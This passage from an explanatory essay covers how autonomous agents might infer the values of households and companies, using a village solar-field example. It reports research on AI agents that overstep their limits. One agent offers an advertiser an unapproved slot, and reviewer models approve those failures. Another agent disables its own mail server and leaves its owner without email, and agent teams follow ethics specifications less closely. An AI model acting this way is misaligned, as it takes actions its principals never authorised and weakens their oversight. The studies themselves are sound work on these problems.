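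Groups reduce these risks but don't remove them. Among the Swiss travellers who cared about time, one in five choices contradicted their group's value system. Someone halfway between two groups has to be assigned to one, and the agent will then treat her as a typical member. It would be safer to use a group's value system as a first guess for a new person and replace it as evidence about her accumulates.

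Neither approach can include people who provided no evidence. Abia and colleagues point out that 137,622 people took part in the 2023 Paris participatory budget, in which residents decide how to spend public money. It was one of the most successful of its kind, but only about 6.5% of the city's population took part. In Súdwest-Fryslân the share was about 2%. The influence terms in the distance formula could partly correct for this, for example by counting young residents more heavily if few of them answered. But the terms can't help if the young people who answered differ from those who didn't, and they lose their effect as the exponent grows. A council that chose a very egalitarian exponent to protect minorities would therefore give up its main tool for correcting an unrepresentative sample.

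Before arguing about exponents or the number of groups, the council could check whether either choice changes the decision. If every group's value system favours the same plan for the solar field, how they are combined makes no difference. If they favour different plans, the council can use the separate value systems to look for solutions that an average would hide. With a weight of 0.4 for safety, the agent in Anke's street would keep a moderate reserve for everyone, which might suit Jelle but be more than three households want and less than Tjitske needs. With separate value systems showing that one household cares a great deal about blackouts and the others much less, the agent can keep enough power to run one oxygen machine through the night and sell the rest.

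## Inferring the values of an organisation

Suppose the company behind the solar field has an agent of its own, which answers letters from the village. The farmer next to the site asks the company to keep the panels 50 metres further from his land, which would cost it €40,000. To reply, the agent needs to know what the company cares about, and it could look in three places.

The company's website lists respect for neighbours first among its values, which suggests that the agent should grant the farmer's request. Its employees talk mostly about keeping their word to landowners. Nobody has promised him anything, so they would probably want to visit him before deciding. The company granted only two of the 20 similar requests in its files, both when a refusal would have delayed a permit, so an agent that followed past decisions would turn the farmer down.

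### What it means for an organisation to have values

A value is a motive, and a company has no wishes apart from those of the people in it, but the law treats it as separate from them. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) gives the corporation as its main example of a non-human collective agent, because corporations own property, make contracts and go to court in their own names. A company can therefore be an autonomous agent's principal, but somebody has to decide what counts as evidence of its values.

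The best argument for using official values is that people with the authority to speak for the company approved them. Employees and customers can quote them, and managers have to explain themselves if they act against them. Some companies provide something close to a grounding. Biogen, a biotechnology company, lists "pioneering" as a value and explains it with examples of conduct, such as employees being open about what they don't know. But an agent can't determine from an unweighted list of values whether respect for neighbours is worth €40,000.

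Management researchers more often look at what members share. A common definition by Charles O'Reilly and Jennifer Chatman describes an organisation's culture as norms and values that are "widely shared and strongly held". This definition suits an agent because culture matters most when no rule covers a choice. Li, Mai and colleagues (2018) point out in *Measuring Corporate Culture Using Machine Learning* that employees inevitably face choices that nobody could regulate in advance. An agent that answers letters will also face such choices.

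However, members may share a bad habit. Wells Fargo, an American bank, included ethics or integrity among its core values while its employees opened more than two million accounts without customers' authorisation. Investigators blamed the culture of the division involved. An agent that had learned the bank's values from those employees would also have opened unauthorised accounts.

Like Anke's purchases, the company's rules and decisions are attractive as evidence because they require it to give something up. But they are just as ambiguous. The company may have refused 18 farmers because it puts profit first, or because its bank would not finance a change of plan.

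Some evidence suggests that a company's values are more than those of its current staff. In *Set in Stone*, Li, Liu and colleagues found that firms with strong cultures tend to keep them for the next decade, and traced most of the variation to lasting differences between firms dating from their founding. But companies might maintain these differences by hiring people who already fit in, so the persistence does not show whether the values belong to the company itself or to its staff.

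### Official values and employees' accounts

MIT Sloan Management Review's *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* describes a study by Sull and colleagues that compared official values with what employees wrote about their companies. More than 80% of nearly 700 large companies published official values. Integrity was the most common, at 65%, followed by collaboration at 53%.

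To measure how much a company emphasised a value, the researchers divided one by the number of values it listed. Innovation was one of four values at the broker Charles Schwab and one of 19 at Quicken Loans, so it scored 25% and 5%. They then ranked each company within its industry. To measure employees' views, they used 1.2 million reviews from Glassdoor, where people review their employers anonymously. A company's score for integrity was the share of reviews discussing integrity that were positive.

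The comparison covered nine values across 444 companies. All nine correlations were very weak, and those for collaboration, customer orientation, execution and diversity were negative. The article concludes that there is no correlation, although its notes report statistically significant results for agility, innovation and respect. That significance makes little practical difference, because with 444 companies a correlation of about 0.12 is significant at the 1% level but explains less than 2% of the variation.

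Given these results, an agent can't assume that a company is unusually good at whatever it advertises. But the results don't prove that companies break their promises. A company may stress integrity because it has just had a scandal, or its employees may judge its integrity more harshly because it claims to value it.

Employees' accounts can contain warnings that official values do not. In the years before the Wells Fargo scandal, the bank's employees were nearly twice as likely as those of other large banks to discuss integrity in reviews of their employer, and half as likely to discuss it positively, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Measuring Culture in Leading Companies*. This is a single case examined after the scandal, so we can learn little from it about how often such a warning would be a false alarm.

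### What executives talk about

Li, Mai and colleagues scored companies on innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork, the five values that earlier researchers had found most often on the websites of large American firms. They based the scores on 217,387 earnings calls, in which executives discuss their company's results with financial analysts, and mainly used the question-and-answer part.

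An executive can talk about teamwork without using the word, so the researchers needed a longer list of words for each value. They used word embedding, which turns each word into a list of numbers based on the words that appear within five places of it. In their simplified example, each of three words gets five numbers, one for how often each of five neighbouring words appears near it.

| Word | share | fruitful | joint | oversight | proper |
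|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| collective | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| partnership | 3 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| governance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

Cosine similarity measures how closely two rows match in their proportions. It multiplies the rows entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the total by the product of the rows' lengths. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For "collective" and "partnership" this gives 77 / (8.19 × 9.70) = 0.97, while for "collective" and "governance" it gives 14 / (8.19 × 13.49) = 0.13. The real model uses a neural network to summarise each word's neighbours across all the calls.

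For teamwork, the researchers began with seed words such as "collaboration" and "cooperation". They found the words closest to each seed, then the words closest to those, and kept the ones most similar to the average of the seeds. A company's teamwork score is the frequency of these words in its calls. The list for innovation includes "creativity" and "the proof is in the pudding".

The reason to listen to executives is that they shape the organisation's culture. More than half of the senior executives in an earlier survey named the current chief executive as the main influence on it. The scores also agreed with outside markers of good practice for all five values. But a word count measures how often executives mention a value, not what they would give up for it. An executive who apologises for poor teamwork may also use the same words as one who boasts about good teamwork. Because the method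 starts from values that companies advertise, it can't discover values they don't advertise, such as obedience.

### What employees write

Employees rarely use the official vocabulary. Nearly 80,000 of the Glassdoor reviewers discussed integrity, but fewer than 5,000 used the word, and many wrote about "shady" conduct or cutting corners instead. The Culture 500 project, which produced the review data for the comparison with official values, spent three years building a dictionary of more than 20,000 terms, with exceptions such as ignoring "vision" near "dental". *Extracting organizational culture from text* (2024) objects that nobody had published objective evidence of this dictionary's validity, and that the dictionary based on earnings calls has no direct link to a theory of culture.

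*CultureBERT* (Koch and Pasch, 2023) uses language models instead of word counts to classify reviews by four types of organisational culture: clan (collaboration and trust), adhocracy (change and risk-taking), market (achievement and competition) and hierarchy (stability and rules). Three people read 2,000 reviews and marked whether each one fitted a type, contradicted it or gave no information about it. They also chose the dominant type in each review. Koch and Pasch trained the models on 1,400 reviews and tested them on 400.

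The models matched the human labels 16 to 28 percentage points more often than dictionary methods did, and 5 to 15 points more often than classifiers that learn from word frequencies. The human labels were uncertain too, since all three readers agreed on the dominant type for only 934 of the 2,000 reviews. Four types are also too few for most decisions. An agent that learns the solar company has a market culture might still not know how the company regards its neighbours.

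Before an agent relies on shared values, it should check that the members share any. Marchetti and Puranam (2022), in *Organizational cultural strength as the negative cross-entropy of mindshare*, measure this from the share of attention that each employee gives to different topics. For employees with shares p and q, they calculate

cross-entropy = −(p₁ × ln q₁ + p₂ × ln q₂ + …)

and average it in both directions and over all pairs of employees. The strength of the culture is this average with a minus sign, so values closer to zero mean a stronger culture. Here are three invented companies with two employees and two topics each.

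| Company | First employee (safety, speed) | Second employee (safety, speed) | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both care mainly about safety | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | −0.50 |
| Neither has a clear priority | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.69 |
| They disagree | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | −1.33 |

The employees' values have the same average in the last two companies, but an agent should treat the two companies differently. A balanced decision will probably upset no one in the company where nobody has a clear priority, but in the company where employees disagree, the agent would either be taking sides or following an average that neither side holds.

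Marchetti and Puranam applied the measure to 2.9 million reviews of about 95,000 American firms. As theory predicts, older, smaller and more geographically concentrated firms had stronger cultures. They caution that, on a conservative reading, the measure describes only the employees who write reviews.

### What newer language models change

*Dissecting Corporate Culture Using Generative AI* (Li, Mai and colleagues, 2023; in print 2026) compares how executives, employees and financial analysts discuss culture. Three of the researchers had also worked on the earnings-call scores. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified the type of culture in 98.5% of 200 passages that people had labelled. Employees wrote most about collaboration and people, while executives and analysts also stressed innovation and performance. Analysts paid relatively more attention to integrity and risk. Each group seems to notice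 what affects it, so even an accurate language model will reproduce one group's view if it reads only that group's texts.

Scoring a whole document is much less reliable than identifying the topic of a passage. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) asked seven language models to score the executives' answers from 1,946 earnings calls on several qualities, including the same five values. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.76 for innovation but only 0.32 for integrity. For integrity, just 13% of the variation in scores came from differences between calls on which the models agreed. The rest depended on which model did the scoring. The models' stated confidence did not help identify the better scores.

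Averaging the scores from all seven models improved reliability. For integrity, the estimated reliability of the ranking of calls rose to 0.76, where 1 is perfect, but the reliability of the scores themselves reached only 0.51. The averages correlated at 0.56 with the older dictionary's overall culture scores, so the two methods measure noticeably different things. The study does not show which is closer to the truth.

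The researchers chose the seven models, all inexpensive, in November 2025. When Boustanifar and Mansouri repeated part of the test with two models from September 2026, agreement improved but remained incomplete for two of the three measures they tried. They did not retest the culture scores. Of the older findings, the advantage of reading over counting words still seems reliable, but the scores of individual companies deserve less trust. The weak link between official values and reviews was found with the older dictionary method, so the comparison would be worth repeating with current models.

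These studies mostly compare companies with each other on one value at a time, to explain things like mergers and share prices. The solar company's agent needs to compare values within one company. Even with better models, the agent couldn't infer whether respect outweighs cost from the fact that the company mentions respect more often than its competitors do.

### What past decisions reveal

An organisation's past decisions can indicate how much weight it gives to different facts. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) describes each case by a list of facts and uses a statistical model to find how strongly each fact predicts the organisation's decision. It does the same for a language model that decides the same cases, then compares the two sets of weights by cosine similarity. This can reveal when the language model makes the same decisions as the organisation for different reasons.

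*Inferring the values of people and organisations to guide autonomous agents* first tested its method on 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights about fair trials, described by 45 yes-or-no features such as delays and access to counsel. Ten language models' similarity to the court ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, and neither price nor general ability predicted it. Telling the models which facts the court treated as strong, moderate or weak indicators raised the similarity of GPT-5.4-nano, the worst model, by 0.91.

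The method worked far worse on 1,000 German consumer credit cases, where the similarity never rose above 0.21. The historical pattern gave the applicant's sex and marital status about as much weight as length of employment. When the researchers described the pattern to five language models, the models relied more on legitimate facts, such as the state of the applicant's current account, but no more on sex or foreign-worker status. They may have been avoiding discrimination or may simply have been bad at the task, since their accuracy was close to chance. It is also unclear whether the weights reflect the bank's priorities, because the labels "good" and "bad" may record how the borrowers' loans turned out.

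Even with clean data, these weights apply to facts, not values. Someone still has to supply the grounding that links a short loan to prudence or a long delay to unfairness. If a bank discriminated in the past, its agent should not continue the practice. Weller and Barkett ask whether the target should be past practice, stated ethical commitments or current regulation, and leave the choice to whoever governs the system. A sensible approach is to let law and official commitments set limits, and to infer the weights within those limits from past decisions.

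This research covers only a court and a set of loans. Most work on value inference studies individuals, and there is little evidence on whether an agent that infers an organisation's values would serve it better than one that just follows written instructions.

### Who is missing from the evidence

Each source gives a partial view, and its bias depends on who produced it and why.

| Evidence | What it shows best | Main distortion | Who is missing |
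|---|---|---|---|
| Official values | What leaders want others to expect | Public relations | Most employees |
| Earnings calls | What executives stress to investors | Reasons to impress the market | Everyone below senior management |
| Employee reviews | How people behave at work | Reviewers choose themselves | Silent employees, customers and suppliers |
| Analysts' reports | How informed outsiders see the company | Interest in the share price | Neighbours and small suppliers |
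| Past decisions | What wins when values conflict | Old prejudices and outside constraints | People who never applied or complained |

To limit bias, Glassdoor allows each person one review per company per year and requires people to write a review before they can read others, which brings in people with moderate opinions. The Culture 500 project also excluded months with a suspicious surge in favourable reviews. But the average company's reviews represented only about 4% of its workforce, and researchers can't ask the other 96% why they didn't write one. Glassdoor was a partner in the project, so its safeguards need an independent check.

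Nearly all of this research leaves out customers and suppliers. For the solar company, complaints from earlier neighbours and records of payments to local contractors might show more about respect than anything its employees write. Small organisations have little choice but to use such records. A village cooperative has no earnings calls and few online reviews, but it has minutes, contracts and members who can answer questions.

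### Who may speak for the organisation

Even if the agent knew the company's values perfectly, it might not have the authority to promise the farmer his 50 metres. The difference between knowledge and authority has legal consequences. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a tribunal that held an airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. If the farmer sends an agent of his own, the company can't easily tell whether he authorised it or how far its authority goes. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that organisations deal only with registered agents, whose credentials stop working when the customer withdraws permission.

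Current agents often exceed their authority. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., 2026) gave agents a working day in a simulated organisation, with language models playing their coworkers. Across 100 tasks and eleven models, the agents passed 92.8% of the checks whose difficulty was technical, but only 74.9% of those on respecting authority and ownership.

In one task, the agent managed a television station's schedule, and a network broadcast displaced an advertiser's show. In two of three attempts, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, the best agent in the study, offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. It could have learned from the advertiser's contract, which was in its files, that it needed written approval. It later tried to withdraw one of the offers, but the advertiser had already read it.

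The sales manager might well have agreed to the slot. An agent that is good at inferring values could be especially prone to this mistake, because it would often be right about what the manager wants. More reasoning only partly helps. At higher reasoning settings, the models' failures to do something required fell by 30%, but their failures to hold back fell by only 10%.

Asking a second model to review the work is not enough either. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether the agent had handled each day well, without showing them the specific checks. Four of the five objected to fewer than half of the failed days. They approved both days with the unauthorised offer every time, and one said the agent had the authority to schedule the slot. A company should therefore write down who may promise what, and have software hold back any message containing an unapproved promise.

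The failure rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development. The simulated colleagues may also have been more patient than real ones.

### Policies, managers and practice

The solar company's policy might forbid changes to an approved plan, while a manager tells the agent to keep the farmer happy and colleagues routinely move a few panels without asking. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 200 publications and arranges values in three levels: universal values, those of a nation or industry, and those of an organisation. Higher levels constrain lower ones, so an agent should refuse an unlawful instruction, whoever gives it. But the scheme does not rank the sources of instruction inside a company, such as its policy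 and its managers, and it leaves out individuals' values.

Within a company, a reasonable order of precedence is written policy, then managers' instructions, then practice. Managers get their authority from the organisation, so they can fill gaps in a policy but can't override it unless it allows them to make exceptions. Practice comes last because it may have developed without anyone's approval, but it can still show how people interpret vague terms such as "reasonable distance". If everyone ignores a rule, the agent should ask whether it still applies. The rule may be obsolete, or staff may be engaging in misconduct, as Wells Fargo staff did when they opened accounts without customers' permission.

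An order of priority does not help when the agent has to satisfy several policies at once. The farmer might ask what compensation he can get and what his neighbour received. The agent should answer the first question and keep the neighbour's contract private. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, tested nine language models on such requests in 30 simulated companies and found errors in 33.1% of cases.

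Managers can also contradict each other. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) describes an agent that takes requests from a whole team with overlapping chains of command. One participant suggested a code of conduct for agents across the organisation, with additional norms for each team. This would help if the code also named who settles conflicts between managers, because otherwise the agent may obey whoever wrote last.

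Giving every agent a company's values does not guarantee that the agents will uphold them when they work together. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents in 12 consultancy and software scenarios. The teams achieved better business results but followed their ethical specification less closely.

### When an employee disagrees

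Suppose Femke, who manages the solar project, thinks the farmer deserves his 50 metres, while the company's policy is to refuse. If the company provides her agent, the company is the principal, and the agent should not make the offer just because it has inferred that Femke would like to. It should tell her that the policy prevents the offer, and help her put her case to someone who can change the decision. If Femke uses an agent of her own, it can help her argue her case, refuse a task or look for another job, but it can't commit the company.

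The company's agent should also be careful with what it learns about Femke. She may have told it in confidence that she finds the policy shameful, and her manager may ask it whether the team supports the project. In *CoworkerBench*, even the three strongest configurations failed 31.4% of the checks on keeping confidences. When agents failed on discretion, they most often refused to share a secret but hinted at it while refusing. An employer that wants honest objections should therefore not let the agent build profiles of its employees' values from their messages.

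There is almost no research on how an agent should handle such conflicts. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that had to choose between obeying its owner and keeping a secret for someone else. To keep the secret, it disabled its own mail server, which left its owner without email. The paper asks who defines an agent's values and who is responsible when they conflict, and says that it has no answer. Until there is one, the safest course for Femke's agent is to leave the farmer's request open, tell him that a person will decide, and send that person both the policy and her objection.

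## Turning inferred values into an agent's decisions

Suppose Anke's agent has a list of values, a grounding and weights that describe her accurately. To vote on the solar field or run her battery, it also needs a rule for turning these into a choice, and two reasonable rules can produce opposite votes from the same values.

### Sums, rankings and limits

The agent picks the option with the highest total under the weighted sum used so far. For a long series of decisions, it trains a policy to maximise the weighted reward. The policy suits only the weights used in training, so if Anke starts to care more about money, the agent has to retrain or switch to a policy it prepared in advance.

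Under a strict ranking, a lower value never outweighs a higher one. The agent keeps the options that score best on the top value, compares those on the next value, and continues until one option is left. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention a reinforcement learning agent by Rodríguez-Soto and others that uses such a ranking and also obeys norms while pursuing its own goals. A strict ranking would suit the neighbour who thinks no saving justifies turbines in view of the churchyard.

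Learned scores are almost never exactly equal, so cost almost never affects the choice. If one site scores 8.01 for landscape and another 8.00, the agent picks the first even if it costs a million euros more. Ignoring small differences lets cost matter, but it can make the agent's preferences circular. For example, the agent might ignore differences in landscape below 0.5 and then prefer the cheaper site.

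| Site | Landscape | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | €1 million |
| B | 8.4 | €2 million |
| C | 8.8 | €3 million |

A beats B on cost, B beats C on cost, and C beats A on landscape, so the pairwise comparisons form a cycle. The agent can avoid this by comparing every site with the one that scores best on landscape, which is C at 8.8. Only B is within 0.5 of that score, and B is cheaper than C, so the agent picks B. But if the developer then withdraws C, B has the best landscape score. A is within 0.5 of it and cheaper, so the agent switches to A, even though it would not have picked C anyway.

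The agent can also treat some values as limits. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) describes norms as conditions to fulfil and values as objectives to pursue. It notes that setting a threshold on a value combines the two, so that the agent looks for the best option among those that meet it. An overnight reserve of electricity for Tjitske's oxygen machine would be such a limit. Under a weighted sum alone, a high enough electricity price could justify selling that reserve.

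Limits have a drawback too, because they may rule out very good options. On a night when Tjitske is in hospital, for example, the reserve protects nobody and the street still loses the income. Someone has to review the limits from time to time. The limits also need an order of priority for when the agent can't meet them all, such as on the third day of a blackout.

### What weights cannot select

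Here are three plans for the street's battery, with scores for safety and income.

| Rule | All for safety (1, 0) | All for income (0, 1) | Balanced (0.45, 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Weighted sum, 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Lowest of the two scores | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Product of the two scores | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

No set of weights gives the balanced plan the highest score. If safety has a weight of w, the first plan scores w and the second scores 1 − w. One of these is always at least 0.5, while the balanced plan always scores 0.45. Yet neither of the other plans is better on both values, and many households would probably choose the balanced one. An agent could not infer any weights that fit that choice.

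The weighted sum is partly defensible if the decision comes up every day, because the agent could alternate between the two extreme plans and average 0.5 on each value, which is more than the balanced plan scores on either. But that average does little to help Tjitske if the blackout comes on a day when the agent is following the income plan. Alternating is also impossible for a one-off decision, such as whether to build a solar field.

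Choosing the plan whose lowest score is highest solves the problem but ignores every score except the lowest. This rule would select (0.45, 0.45) over (0.44, 1), giving up 0.55 in income to gain 0.01 in safety. Adding a tenth of the sum of the scores to the lowest score corrects this case, because the totals become 0.54 and 0.584, but someone still has to justify using a tenth.

Multiplying the scores also favours balance, but only if the scale has a meaningful zero, as with the council's choice between groups. *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) combines equality and fairness in a simulated society by multiplying their scores, which range from −1 to 1. Two negative scores would give a positive product, so the formula reverses the sign in that case. But when only one score is negative, the formula penalises improvement in the other.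 If equality scores −0.5, for example, raising fairness from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the combined score from −0.1 to −0.4. Shifting both scales to start at zero would avoid this.

Rules that multiply scores or take the lowest one are also harder to use over time. Suppose a plan scores (1, 0) in the morning and (0, 1) in the evening. Multiplying the scores within each period gives 0 both times, but the day's totals are (1, 1), with a product of 1. A weighted sum gives the same result whether it is calculated for each period and added up or calculated from the day's totals, which is a large part of its appeal in reinforcement learning. With the other rules, somebody has to decide whether the street should be balanced every hour, day or month, and the agent has to keep track of the totals so far.

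Combining the values can also wait until after the search for plans. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) treats each value as a separate objective and optimises them together, whether or not they are compatible. A search like this can return every plan that cannot be improved on one value without doing worse on another, which would include the balanced plan. The street's residents then choose from the list. This works for a yearly decision but not for one the agent makes every hour.

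### Choosing rules instead of actions

A street or a council may prefer to fix rules in advance and leave the individual actions to whoever has to follow them. Montes and Sierra describe earlier work by Serramià and colleagues in which a function states how far each candidate norm supports each value, and an algorithm finds the best set of norms that don't conflict. Suppose Anke's street gives safety a weight of 0.4 and income 0.6, and considers three rules with these invented scores:

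| Candidate rule | Safety (0.4) | Income (0.6) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent must keep a 30% reserve | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.14 |
| The agent may sell everything | −0.9 | 0.6 | 0.00 |
| No household may exceed a cap on evening use | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

The reserve and the permission to sell everything contradict each other, so the street can adopt only one. The best set is the reserve and the cap, with a total of 0.32. Software can handle much longer lists by giving each norm a yes-or-no variable and ruling out combinations that conflict.

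Adding up the scores assumes that each rule does the same amount of good regardless of the others. If the cap already leaves plenty of power in the battery every night, the reserve adds little safety, but the sum still includes its full score. Montes and Sierra avoid this problem by simulating the norms together and judging the outcome.

One example is a society of 200 agents with random initial wealth, ten of whom try to evade tax. Four norms set the tax rates for five wealth groups, how the revenue is shared among those groups, the chance of catching an evader and the size of the fine. Equality depends on the Gini index, a standard measure of how unevenly wealth is distributed. Fairness is the share of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A genetic algorithm starts with random settings for the norms, runs the society under each, and scores the final state.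 It then combines the better settings into new ones, carries over a few of the best unchanged, and repeats. The Shapley value measures how much each norm contributes to the result.

The simulation is only as reliable as its model of behaviour and its definitions. In this example, evaders always try to evade, so a fine can punish them without deterring them. Because fairness is defined as evaders being poor, the search will tend to favour fines that ruin people. A town using such a method should examine the society it produces as well as the score.

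### Giving a language model a profile

An agent built on a language model can skip the formulas and instead read a description of Anke's values along with the question, then answer in line with those values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested several ways of doing this, using answers to Schwartz's 57-item portrait questionnaire as profiles.

Their main method gives the model only the values relevant to the question. Another model first rates each of the 19 values for relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. The software multiplies each rating by the user's centred score for that value and keeps the two values with the highest products. Suppose Anke's centred scores are 0.7 on self-direction, 0.5 on care for nature and 0.8 on personal security, and the question is about the solar field. If the relevance ratings are 1 for the first two and 0.5 for security, the products are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. The prompt then names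 self-direction and care for nature but leaves out security, although it is her highest score. The prompt also names up to two relevant values that she scores below her own average, so that the model gives them less attention.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh combined this prompt with two methods that act inside the model. Activation steering adds a pattern associated with a value to the model's internal activity as it writes. Fine-tuning trains a small add-on for each value, using pairs of responses in which only one response expresses that value.

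To test the methods, the researchers wrote 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict and chose 152 very different profiles from a sample of 959 Americans. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, gave advice on scenarios held back for testing. GPT-4o-mini then rated how strongly each response expressed each value, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's profile, counting only the relevant values. Another model scored the logic of the advice from 1 to 5.

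| What the model had to go on | Correlation with the profile | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| The user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| The full profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| The most relevant values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| The most relevant values, with activation steering | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| The most relevant values, with fine-tuning | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographics did not help here, and choosing the relevant values worked better than supplying all of them. The four prompts also tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ranked in the same order. The weaker logic scores may be partly due to the judge scoring too low, since human readers gave the fine-tuned responses 3.88.

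Even the best correlation is low enough that many responses could put a user's values in the wrong order. When 51 people compared responses with and without the targeted prompt, the prompt raised their ratings of the two chosen values only slightly, from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale, and left their ratings of other values unchanged. This test did not include the stronger methods.

The study also measures the values expressed in advice, which may not match the action recommended. A response could praise independence and still recommend that Anke buy a share in the solar field. Before such a model votes for her, someone should compare its choices with hers.

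### Which values resist

Self-enhancement values, such as power, wealth and achievement, were the hardest to steer. The correlation for the best method ranged from 0.41 to 0.61, depending on the user's top value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model's training to be considerate and cautious works against people who put status or money first.

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, looked at the strength as well as the direction of the values expressed in a text. They told ten language models to answer 500 prompts as someone who strongly or slightly supports or rejects a given value, and did this for 32 values, duties and rights. Direct ratings of the answers by models were unreliable, because different models often disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed a value. The researchers instead had a judge model rank each answer among reference texts of known strength,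 and converted its position into a score from −10 to 10. This reduced disagreements about direction from 48% to 29%.

Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini-2.5 and GLM-4 changed their answers most. Phi-4 and Claude-4 changed least, and hardly moved on benevolence and universalism even when told to reject them strongly. That fits Poole and Jahanbakhsh's suspicion. But conformity was the hardest value to shift in this study, and barely moved in either direction. Hedonism and most rights were easy to strengthen and hard to weaken, while security mostly moved down because the models already gave it so much weight. The studies measure different things, since a model that already favours a user's top value can match her profile well without changing its answers at all.

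Kim and colleagues also gave models several values at once. Similar values combined roughly as instructed, but when values were opposed, one tended to dominate. In tests with five values at different strengths, the one marked as strongest largely determined the result. Values that the model was supposed to reject mostly weakened instead of reversing. If Anke's agent is given weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it may therefore behave almost as if only the first mattered. The models in both studies are well behind those of late 2026, and newer ones may handle proportions better, but it would be unwise to assume so. When the trade-off matters, the agent can use the language model to score each option on each value, then do the arithmetic in ordinary software.

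Profiles did help with prediction. Kim and colleagues built them for 22 American demographic groups from 5% of an opinion survey, and used them to predict each group's most common answers. Average accuracy was 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points higher than with a prompt that only named the group. However, these predictions were for groups, not individual members.

A profile that improves advice can also make it more persuasive. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that someone could use the same methods to influence a person with messages tailored to her values. The solar company could use Anke's profile this way. Her agent should keep the profile private and tell her when her values have shaped its advice.

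### Acting when the values are uncertain

So far the agent has known what Anke values, but more often several candidate value systems will fit the evidence about equally well. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that she mainly wants to run her own supply, with weights of 0.8 for self-determination and 0.2 for cooperation, and a 40% chance that these weights are reversed. It has to vote on the solar field tomorrow. The alignment scores, again invented, run from 0 to 10.

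| Vote | Self-determination | Cooperation | Score if she wants independence | Score if she wants cooperation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 5.08 |
| Against | 8 | 1 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 4.92 |
| Abstain | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.00 |

If the agent simply adopted the likelier value system, it would vote against. The expected scores slightly favour voting for, because Anke would lose more from a wrong vote against. The three options are so close that it might seem not to matter which one the agent picks, but a question would be worth a good deal. If Anke could tell it which description is right, it would vote against with a probability of 60% and for with a probability of 40%, and the expected score would be

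0.6 × 6.6 + 0.4 × 7.6 = 7.0

Asking therefore gains 7.0 − 5.08 = 1.92 points. If Anke would accept a result at most one point worse to avoid the interruption, the agent should ask.

Her answer may be unreliable, especially if she has never thought about the choice. If it points to the right value system only 80% of the time, the expected score after asking is 6.2 and the gain shrinks to 1.12, so asking is only just worthwhile. If the agent had been 95% sure that she wanted independence, even a perfect answer would have raised the expected score by only 0.26, and the agent should have voted without asking. If both value systems had favoured the same vote, the answer would have been worth nothing for this decision, however uncertain the agent was. Uncertainty about values is a reason to ask only when the answer could change this decision or a later one.

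The calculation assumes that a point matters equally to Anke under both descriptions of her. If a point under the cooperative description mattered only half as much, the expected scores would be 3.56 for and 4.44 against, and the agent's best guess would change. Nothing in her past choices shows how points under the two descriptions compare. When the result depends on that comparison, the agent has a good reason to avoid relying on expected scores.

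The agent can then look for an option that is acceptable under every plausible value system. If Anke's minimum is 4.5, voting for fails if she wants independence, voting against fails if she wants cooperation, and only abstaining passes, though it isn't the best option under either value system. With more candidate value systems, perhaps no option would pass, and a single far-fetched candidate could rule out every option. The agent could ignore candidates below some probability, but it shouldn't ignore even a small chance that, for example, a neighbour depends on an oxygen machine, so the cut-off should be lower when a mistake would do serious harm.

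Neither description covers how the panels would affect the view. If Anke would hate to see them from her kitchen, the whole table is irrelevant, and asking her to choose between independence and cooperation would not reveal her objection. An open question, such as what she would want to know before voting, lets her mention something missing from the list.

Sometimes the agent should hand the decision to Anke, not just ask about her priorities. It should do so when the choice is hard to reverse, when the remaining candidates differ on something serious, or when her answer raises considerations it can't score. It should also do so when the decision needs her consent. Murukannaiah and colleagues describe two views of consent, as an internal choice or as an act of communication that gives someone else a power. Under either view, correctly predicting that Anke would agree is not the same as her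 agreeing. If the solar company wants to run a cable under her garden, her agent shouldn't sign for her, even if it is almost certain that she would say yes.

### Agents with different principals

Suppose every household in the street has its own agent, and each agent has inferred its household's values perfectly, but the households share one battery. If each agent draws power early to protect its own household, the battery may be empty by evening, which no household wanted.

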